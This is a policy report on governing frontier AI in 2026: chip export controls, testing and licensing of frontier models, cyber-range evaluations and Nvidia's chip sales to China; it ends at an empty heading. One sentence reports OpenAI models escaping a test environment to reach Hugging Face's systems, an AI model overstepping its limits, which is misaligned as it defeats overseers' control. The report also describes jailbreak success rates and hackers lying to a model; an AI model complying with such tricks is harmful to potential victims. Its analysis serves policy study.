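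Supporters of chip controls see good reason to worry about foreign developers. Anthropic says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers have also released many capable models with open weights, which lets users remove any safeguards.

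Sastry and colleagues add that rules on deployment come too late even at home. A single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so the authorities may never find it, and thieves or foreign agents who steal the weights won't obey the rules. A single use can also cause harm far away, for instance if a model designs a pathogen and someone circulates the design.

Chip controls have gaps here too. They slow a careless developer but don't make it more careful, and they cannot recall weights that are already public. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that some dangerous models may need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

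Because chips can be moved between countries, governments that want to keep them from Chinese developers must also restrict sales to other countries. According to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), the November 2026 rule that ended the Diffusion Rule requires a licence for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) counts the diplomatic rifts caused by such unequal access among the main weaknesses of chip controls.

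Supporters have proposed ways to make the controls less burdensome. Feith backs a bill that would speed up exports to trusted partners. AI Frontiers suggests that other countries rent chips in American or allied data centres, where the operator can check who is using them and for what. Sastry and colleagues would exempt ordinary electronics, since only about one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a high-end AI chip for data centres. None of these proposals would fully satisfy a government that wants computing power on its own soil. Much of its objection is to depending on America, and it would still do so if it rented chips there.

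### Who holds the view now

Research institutes with quite different politics support tight controls. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* makes the conservative case. Writing for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of protecting loopholes that China exploits in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*. McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, also supports tight controls. He worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council (ChinaTalk, *AI Hardware Net Assessment*), so he has a record to defend.

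Chip controls have support from both parties in Congress. Senate Democrats, among them Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, pressed President Trump on China when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported. Allegations in November that Nvidia chips had reached China through a customer in Singapore strengthened their position. The Republican senator Jim Banks wants export controls in the annual defence bill and names three Republican colleagues who have their own proposals, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). In a poll that IANS cites, 57% of Americans favoured strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them.

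McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would extend the controls on chipmaking tools to ASML's best older lithography machines, which China can still buy.

Anthropic is the most outspoken AI company in support of chip controls. Its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) backed the Diffusion Rule. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told the Senate that chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic gains from the controls because they restrict its Chinese competitors and leave more of the scarce chips for it to buy. It loses few customers because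 it already refuses to serve companies under majority Chinese ownership. Nvidia has an equally plain interest in opposing the controls, because it wants to sell to China.

In *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, Wilkins (2026) suspects that "national security" is a cover for protecting America's economic position. Supporters of chip controls are fairly open about the economic motive. Chhabra's testimony presents a lead in AI as the source of economic growth, technological leadership and military strength.

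## The case for controlling frontier models

People who want governments to control frontier models argue that the harm comes from what a finished model can do, so governments should test the model. An inspector cannot tell by looking at an AI chip whether it is running a weather forecast or searching a bank's software for flaws. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so an agency would have few firms to supervise. Chip controls barely restrict those firms, because the leading ones are American and may buy all the chips they can afford.

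### Three problems

The best-known version of the argument is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), which called for government oversight of what it named "frontier AI". Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which the rules would cover. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. The definition uses "could" because many precautions have to come before anyone knows what a model can do. It excludes narrow models, such as a program built to find toxic molecules, because their makers know what they are for and more targeted laws can deal with them.

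They named three problems with testing models for dangerous capabilities. First, such capabilities can appear unexpectedly, like the "emergent abilities" that researchers had reported in larger models (some dispute how often such jumps really happen). Second, there are too many possible tasks to test them all. Third, users find more abilities after release, which a tester who examined the model on its first day would not have seen. Users may get better results by telling the model to reason step by step, connecting it to a search engine, or training it a little further on specialised data.

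The *deployment safety* problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model in general use. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users look for wording that gets around the refusal. Developers often can't tell from a request whether the user means harm, since a company's security engineer and a burglar may ask the same question about the same lock. A filter strict enough to stop the burglar will also hinder the engineer.

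Refusals have improved since 2023. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% still matters if an attacker can keep trying. Someone who made eight independent attempts at those odds would have about an even chance of succeeding once:

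1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts and applies stricter limits to them.

Anderljung and colleagues called the third problem *proliferation*. A frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars to create in 2023 but was far cheaper to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Other developers also catch up. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a better language model. A developer may also be unable to recall a model once it has been published or stolen. When Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week.

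A regulator has to act before a model's release if the developer can release a dangerous model without knowing it is dangerous, cannot fully control its use and cannot take it back. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted safety standards, reporting that lets officials see what developers are doing, and a means of enforcement. They discussed licensing the deployment of frontier models, and possibly their development, but warned that badly designed rules could stifle useful work.

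### Evidence from simulated attacks

The 2023 paper acknowledged that the models then in use did not appear to have capabilities this dangerous. The strongest evidence that this has changed comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. It builds simulated computer networks, called "cyber ranges", and has models try to take them over.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. It could not complete a second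 range, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version tested in May completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

The network in The Last Ones was small and weakly defended, and the institute had deliberately left a way in. Its next test removed both advantages. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a company network with stronger defences and no planted route. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute published the results on 1 December:

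| OpenAI model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs is a small sample, but it rules out a true success rate below about 78%, at 95% confidence. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. In seven months, the best result went from three successes in ten against a weak network to success every time against a well-defended one.

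The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the results do not reflect what the public versions will do. Testing without safeguards is still reasonable for a case about capability, because it shows what someone who stole the weights, a user who got around the refusals, or the developer's own staff could do with the models.

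A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, found a smaller but still large improvement. It tests models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Sceptics doubt that such scores predict harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes one of their arguments, which is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. The sceptics have a fair point that test scores should not be read as forecasts, because an attacker also needs a motive, a target and a way past the safeguards. Their argument is weaker as a reason for doing nothing, since GPT-5.5 came before the models that beat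 Zero Energy. However, all these results concern computer attacks and are not evidence that models can help someone make a biological weapon.

### What a government can require

The mildest control is testing before release. A developer gives a government body or an outside expert access to the finished model to test it for dangerous abilities. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the results to determine whether the developer releases the model freely, with extra safeguards, or not at all.

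In a *staged release*, selected organisations get the model before the public does. This is most useful in computer security, where attackers and the people who repair software can use the same ability to find flaws. Anthropic voluntarily staged its release when it gave the makers of Firefox the early access that helped them fix so many bugs. Researchers who discover a software flaw already follow a similar custom of keeping it secret until the manufacturer has had time to fix it.

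*Safety duties* apply to the developer throughout. A law can require a company to publish its safety plan, follow it, secure its weights, hire auditors and report accidents. Companies have written such plans voluntarily, but the advocacy group ARI argues that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

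The strongest instrument is the power to block a release. A licensing system keeps a model off the market until an official approves it, which puts the burden of delay and uncertainty on the developer. Under an emergency power, the developer may release the model unless an official steps in. The government then has to discover the danger in time, so this approach depends on good testing and reporting.

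### Executive Order 14409

In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump chose testing and staged release, both voluntary, for any "covered frontier model", which the order defines by ability in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The decision rests on a classified set of tests, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. This approach is closer to the capability argument than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's order, because officials measure what the model can do. But because the tests are classified, developers cannot read the standard in advance, and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it evenly.

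A developer that takes part asks the government whether its model qualifies. If the model qualifies, the government gets access for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", and helps the developer choose those partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore decline to take part, or release its model whatever the testers find.

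An earlier draft of the executive order had a 90-day window, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked that version. He said the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

The order gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to design the voluntary framework (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). It is unclear whether they met the deadline. Before then, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two Anthropic models under export law, which showed that it did not depend on the framework.

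### Who could stop a model under the bills in Congress

House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced the main proposals of 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal AI law that would override state laws. According to the legal research group LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber abilities had helped motivate her.

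The Great American AI Act appeared in early June as a 269-page discussion draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists its main duties for developers of frontier models as publishing a plan for handling catastrophic risk, obtaining a form of outside audit and not punishing whistleblowers. None of these duties would allow an official to stop a model. For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier model development, including any conditions on release, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

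*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as a bill on 23 July, with four more sponsors from both parties. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model, but only after finding that developing, deploying or internally using it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon (including a cyber weapon) that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

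The Secretary would act in two stages:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary must show | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| What the developer can do | Ask for a hearing at the Commerce Department | Sue in the federal district court in Washington |

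Normally the Secretary must warn the developer and let it fix the problem before issuing an order, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The Secretary can limit an order to certain users or purposes. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Anyone who wilfully violates an order can face up to ten years in prison.

The bill's standard is looser than its name suggests, because "imminent" means that the risk is present or impending, even if the harm is far off. A Secretary who distrusted the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra might cite Zero Energy as grounds for an order. OpenAI would answer that the institute had switched those safeguards off, and the dispute would then depend on how easily users can get around the safeguards.

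The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export order on other grounds, such as keeping a model from foreign nationals, might still be possible. States could not require outside approval related to catastrophic risk before a model's release, and this limit on the states has no end date. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project had already complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

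The FRONTIER Act has not become law. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### What testing can miss

All these instruments depend on someone recognising a dangerous model, and the paper that made the case for them also explains why that is hard. Testers cannot try every task, users keep finding new ways to use a model, and a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. A test that stops too soon can also underestimate what a model can do. In the April trials, the AI Security Institute allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

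Tests can also exaggerate how well models would do in a real attack. The models in Zero Energy didn't face staff who might notice an intrusion and shut it down, as a real company may have.

Tests also go out of date quickly. The first two models to beat the Zero Energy range did so in every completed run. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote. Once every strong model beats a range, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which model is the most dangerous.

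Supporters answer that regulators should keep testing after release. The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire licensed outside assessors, who would report at least every six months. The assessors would have seven days to send a new report after concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and 72 hours to alert the Secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk. Later testing helps with a hosted model, which the company can still change or withdraw, but much less with an open-weight one. A bad test result is therefore a good reason to delay a release, even though passing the tests does little to guarantee that a model is safe.

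### Foreign rivals

A second objection is that American rules restrict American companies while Chinese laboratories continue to develop frontier models. Trump made a version of this argument when he rejected the May draft.

Some controls would set American companies back more than others. A 30-day review is equal to 4% to 8% of the 12-to-24-month lead over China that Anthropic thinks possible, and the abandoned 90-day review to 12% to 25%. These delays would not add up from one model to the next if the developer kept training the next model during each review. An order to stop development would set American companies back much more, because China could use that time to catch up.

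The objection is weaker if the aim is to prevent dangerous use by anyone, since the models that beat Zero Energy were American. Supporters can also combine the two approaches, using chip controls to slow developers abroad and model controls to supervise those at home.

### Favouritism and political pressure

Reviews also give officials influence over business. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the June order gives the government a say in which firms get early access. A security company or bank gains an advantage if it receives a powerful model weeks before its competitors, and a developer that wants a quick review has reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

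Large developers can also afford audits more easily than small ones. Legislators usually respond by exempting small companies. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that the largest training runs cost at least tens of millions of dollars, so rules limited to the resulting models automatically exempt smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act goes further and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. This protects start-ups, but it helps a company approaching the threshold less, because its established rivals will already have paid for their lawyers and auditors.

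The bill protects against political abuse better than the executive order does. The Secretary must give reasons, tell Congress within three days and publish final orders, and officials could no longer use another law to do the same thing. But the Secretary is a political appointee and can overrule the department's AI security chief. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final one follows, so a company could lose up to 45 days of sales because of a preliminary judgement. The court can then set aside the final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful, a test that usually favours the government.

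### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier AI laws should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

Regulating companies avoids some of the problems with testing each model. Developers update their models constantly, so a regulator who examines each one must keep deciding whether a change is big enough to need a new review. A company's security, staff and procedures for handling bad news change more slowly and affect every model it makes. A rule that applies only at release also comes too late for models that a company uses internally. In July, OpenAI models in internal use escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems.

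Regulating companies by size can miss a small company with a dangerous model. Size is a reasonable guide to danger only while frontier models remain expensive to make, and a firm that acquires or cheaply copies a strong model could fall below any revenue or spending threshold. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by using both company size and training compute. Its audits and outside assessments depend on the company's size and examine the company as a whole, including its internal use of models. Its emergency power applies to any developer that has trained a model above a compute threshold, however small its business.

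Another version would let the industry regulate itself under government supervision. The libertarian Cato Institute accepts that the risks of frontier AI are real and suggests learning from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American securities brokers, because existing agencies lack the expertise. An article in Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering such a body for AI. Its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, who could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. The article argues that industry capture, the usual fear about self-regulation, is a risk in every form of regulation and that careful design of the body's governance can limit it. Limiting it would be harder than in the securities industry, because there are so few frontier developers that the companies writing the rules would be nearly the same ones that had to obey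 them.

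## The case for regulating uses, and the case for exporting the technology

Chip controls and model controls both focus on the largest AI systems. Some researchers think governments should focus on weapons and harmful uses instead, because many of these need neither scarce chips nor a frontier model. Nvidia and much of the Trump administration argue that the United States gains more security by selling its AI technology widely than by withholding it.

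### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, oppose what they call the "LLM Mirage", the belief that a system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it, and that restricting computing power is therefore enough to prevent misuse. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT.) They argue that officials correctly observed that frontier research needs a great deal of computing power, but then came to treat computing power as a measure of how useful a system would be as a weapon.

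That usefulness also depends on who has the system, what they want and where they use it. A rule based on one number will therefore miss some harmful systems below the threshold and catch harmless ones above it. They argue that limiting compute became an end in itself because the government never defined the harm.

Gupta and Reddie also object to how such rules distribute burdens. Country quotas sort buyers by their countries' alliances, without evidence that a particular buyer is dangerous. Meanwhile, companies sell governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America surveillance systems that don't need a language model, and people there already live with the consequences.

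### Small models in weapons

Gupta and Reddie's main military example comes from Ukraine, whose forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and drones that they put at roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, so by that estimate the Orin's is about 1,100, below the 1,600 at which the strictest chip rules can begin to apply. At two bytes per parameter, a model with five million parameters takes up 10 megabytes, about the size of a few photographs. Limits on data-centre chips or large training runs would not affect such a model.

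Their other example is Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset named after the Chinese term for Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. Its makers intended it for training a model to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. This is weaker evidence than the Ukrainian case, because the dataset shows that somebody wanted such a model but not that China has put one in a missile.

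Gupta and Reddie think small systems matter because they change the cost of war. A drone worth thousands of dollars can destroy equipment worth millions, and American forces rely heavily on expensive ships and aircraft. An enemy can exploit this with less than the best AI, as long as the model helps cheap weapons hit their targets more often.

The Ukrainian example is good evidence that compute limits miss an important kind of military AI. A supporter of chip controls can accept this and still want to restrict the systems that need thousands of chips.

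### Judging a system by its effects

Gupta and Reddie propose defining AI weaponization as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of a system to harm people, property or computer systems, or to give one side an "asymmetric advantage" in a conflict. Harm includes psychological harm, and material help towards either outcome also counts.

The part of the definition about intention covers a terrorist who misuses an ordinary model, but not a scientist who studies poisons. The part about capability covers a system that can design new pathogens or write attacks on unknown software flaws, whatever its developer intended. The dangerous ability must be available immediately or after a minor modification, so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets falls outside the definition.

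They take this approach from the laws of war, which judge weapons largely by their effects. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires states to review the legality of new weapons.

To apply the definition, they propose "live benchmarks", tests that evaluators keep running and updating as the technology changes. Each test specifies the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware.

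| Area | What testers would ask of a system | What they would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Carry out design work, beyond answering factual questions | Whether experts' tools rate the result as dangerous, new and feasible |
| Computer attacks | Write working attacks on software with known flaws | Time taken and rate of success |
| Military operations | Recognise targets or coordinate vehicles | Accuracy with damaged sensors or under jamming |

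The tests would cover chips and datasets as well as finished systems. A company that wanted to export a new chip would have to lend it for testing, and the owners of large datasets would have to provide samples. Outside researchers would use these to build the most capable systems they could, inside a government computing facility with no outside connection. If they produced a dangerous ability on cheaper chips than expected, the Commerce Department would have to revise its export limits.

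Gupta and Reddie therefore keep chip limits and want better evidence for setting them. But if tests showed that a dangerous system runs well on mid-range chips, no export agency could keep those chips from a determined buyer, because millions of people own them, many for playing games. It would be useful for the government to learn that chip controls wouldn't work for that system, but the tests wouldn't provide another means of control. Gupta and Reddie also admit that developers can tailor systems to a benchmark, and that central testing favours those with privileged access to it.

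### What a rule on uses can reach

The capability part of the definition does cover general-purpose models. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably qualify, because it took over a well-defended test network in every run with its safeguards off. For such models, Gupta and Reddie's position is close to that of people who want testing before release. Executive Order 14409 already selects models by their tested ability in cyberattacks.

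Gupta and Reddie argue that in a conflict between great powers, task-specific systems such as target recognition matter more than frontier language models. This is plausible for drones but harder to reconcile with the 2026 results in computer security, where new general-purpose models did things no earlier model had done.

The definition may also be too broad. Gupta and Reddie say "asymmetric advantage" can include intelligence analysis and logistics. A strong general-purpose model can help with both with little or no modification, so almost every frontier model might count as weaponized. Officials would still have to decide which ones to restrict.

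Intent is difficult to check before harm occurs, and Gupta and Reddie concede that it is hard to prove and insufficient for prevention. The state-linked hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 told its model that they were testing defences. Existing "end-use" rules have a similar weakness, because they depend on what the seller knows, and a buyer can lie. A criminal law against misuse punishes people after the event, if a court can reach them, and will not deter a foreign army.

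Governments can act against physical weapons without controlling chips or models. Someone with a design for a chemical weapon still needs ingredients and equipment, and states already control many of these. Those controls work regardless of which model, if any, produced the design. A cyberattack has no comparable step, since a model can carry it out over a network. Regulating uses is therefore weakest against cyberattacks, the danger from frontier models for which there is the most evidence.

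Chatham House also doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint but draws a different conclusion. It expects that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and recommends using several controls at once: limits on training compute, restrictions on what users can ask a model to do, and identity checks for cloud customers. This answers the objection to relying on one measure, but all three controls concern large systems, so none would affect a ten-megabyte model in a drone.

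### Exporting the American "stack"

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. It called for the United States to export its full AI technology stack, meaning chips, models, software, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The White House argued that these countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals. The president signed an executive order the same day directing the Commerce Department to set up a programme through which groups of companies could offer complete packages abroad, with federal financing help.

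The argument for exports rests on the cost of switching suppliers. Engineers write programs for the chips they have, and each program makes switching more expensive, so the next order tends to go to the same company. A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries run on American systems will also tend to adopt American technical standards. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, described success as market share, measured by the proportion of the world's AI tokens that come from American models running on American chips.

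The plan recommended checking the location of exported chips and closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It did not propose selling advanced chips to China. It also encouraged American open-weight models, partly because they could become a global standard.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, applied the market-share argument to China as well. He told a podcaster in April 2026 that giving up that market was "a disservice to our country", according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026). He and others who favour sales also argue that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told a Senate committee on 3 December that America does best when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

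Huang also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He thereby concedes an important point to supporters of chip controls, that relative computing power matters. The remaining dispute is over how many chips China should be able to buy and how advanced they should be.

Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument. It took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 93% of it from data centres, and Huang had earlier put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. The company also has a stake in the debate over models, because freely available models create demand for chips to run them. Huang's statement defends open models as important to innovation and safety research. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a leading site for downloading open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3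 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These interests don't make Huang wrong, but they are a reason to look closely at what happened when Nvidia got permission to sell.

### Selling the H200 to China

The administration first tried the idea with the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. In August 2025, it announced plans to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell some chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, but it sold about $50 million worth.

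President Trump went further in December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping in October. He said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China and pay 25% of the proceeds to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Trump called the payment a tariff, and Technopolis News explains that the chips went through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect it. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration chose to charge for the chips when they entered the country.

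The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its licensing rule on 15 January 2026. Besides the limits on performance and volume, the rule set conditions that *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* (2026) summarises:

- The exporter had to show that sales to China would not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test every shipment to confirm the chips' specifications.
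- The exporter had to list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
- The exporter had to verify the physical security around the chips, as well as limits on remote access and on transferring model weights.

The first condition addressed the complaint that exports leave American developers short of chips. The others dealt with diversion and outside users, and left an approved Chinese company free to train its own models.

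For months, Nvidia sold almost no H200 chips to China. On 14 July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The United States had licensed more buyers by then, but Li (2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*) described continued scrutiny by both governments.

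Beijing had been blocking imports, but in August it began to allow some case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 H200 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). They were intended for Hong Kong, which could not power them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). If 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, the full 200,000 H200s would need roughly 250 megawatts before cooling.

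Sales then picked up. In the quarter to October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. The sales made up only 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and the government's 25% share would have come to $600 million.

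On 17 November, a day after BIS filed new rules on Chinese customers' use of chips abroad, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped. Huang had resigned the week before, and Nvidia reinstated him later in the month. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China. It still expects total revenue to rise 12% from the previous quarter, to about $130 billion, although the coming quarter is a week longer.

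### Dependence and influence

The H200 episode exposes a weakness in the market-share argument, since the buyer's government can also limit sales. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News. China could let in enough chips to help its leading companies and keep the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. Sales on those terms would add to China's computing power without making it much more dependent on America.

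People who favour exports can answer that the offer came too late, after three years of controls had already pushed Chinese customers towards Huawei. One episode cannot settle this, but there is evidence that Chinese dependence on Nvidia has persisted despite the controls. Reuters reporters examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found over $3 billion in projects built around restricted Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026). That total covers planned as well as finished sites, and includes buildings and power systems. Buyers included universities and local government ventures, which suggests that barring Nvidia from a market does not quickly end demand for its products.

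Dependence gives America influence only if America might stop supplying chips. A delivered chip keeps working, so America has to apply pressure by withholding the next generation, repairs or software. Each time it does, it gives other customers a reason to find a second supplier. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Washington restricted the H20, offered to allow it for a fee and then approved a better chip. Chatham House advises middle powers to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control, given how unpredictable American policy has become.

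Selling chips to ByteDance and Tencent also falls far short of exporting the whole stack. Both companies develop their own models, so by Krishnan's measure each token comes from a Chinese competitor's model running on American hardware.

The case for selling to China was politically weak by December 2026. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of risking national security for profit. Both statements appear in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told the committee he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

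The case for exports is stronger in countries that are choosing between American and Chinese suppliers and have no frontier developers of their own. But a data centre in such a country can rent its chips to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) tried to serve both aims in November, when it announced its new restrictions while saying it was committed to the "global adoption of American technology". The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia and four other countries but, as Morrison Foerster explains, makes an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore build a data centre in Jakarta more easily than an Indonesian company can. That protects American market share for now, but gives the Indonesian company a reason to buy from Huawei once Huawei has enough chips to export.

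## Do chip controls hold, and do they slow a rival's models?

Hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have probably reached China illegally, but Chinese developers still have far less computing power than American ones. The controls can therefore cause a shortage even when many chips get past them. It is harder to establish how much of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from that shortage.

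### How many restricted chips reached China

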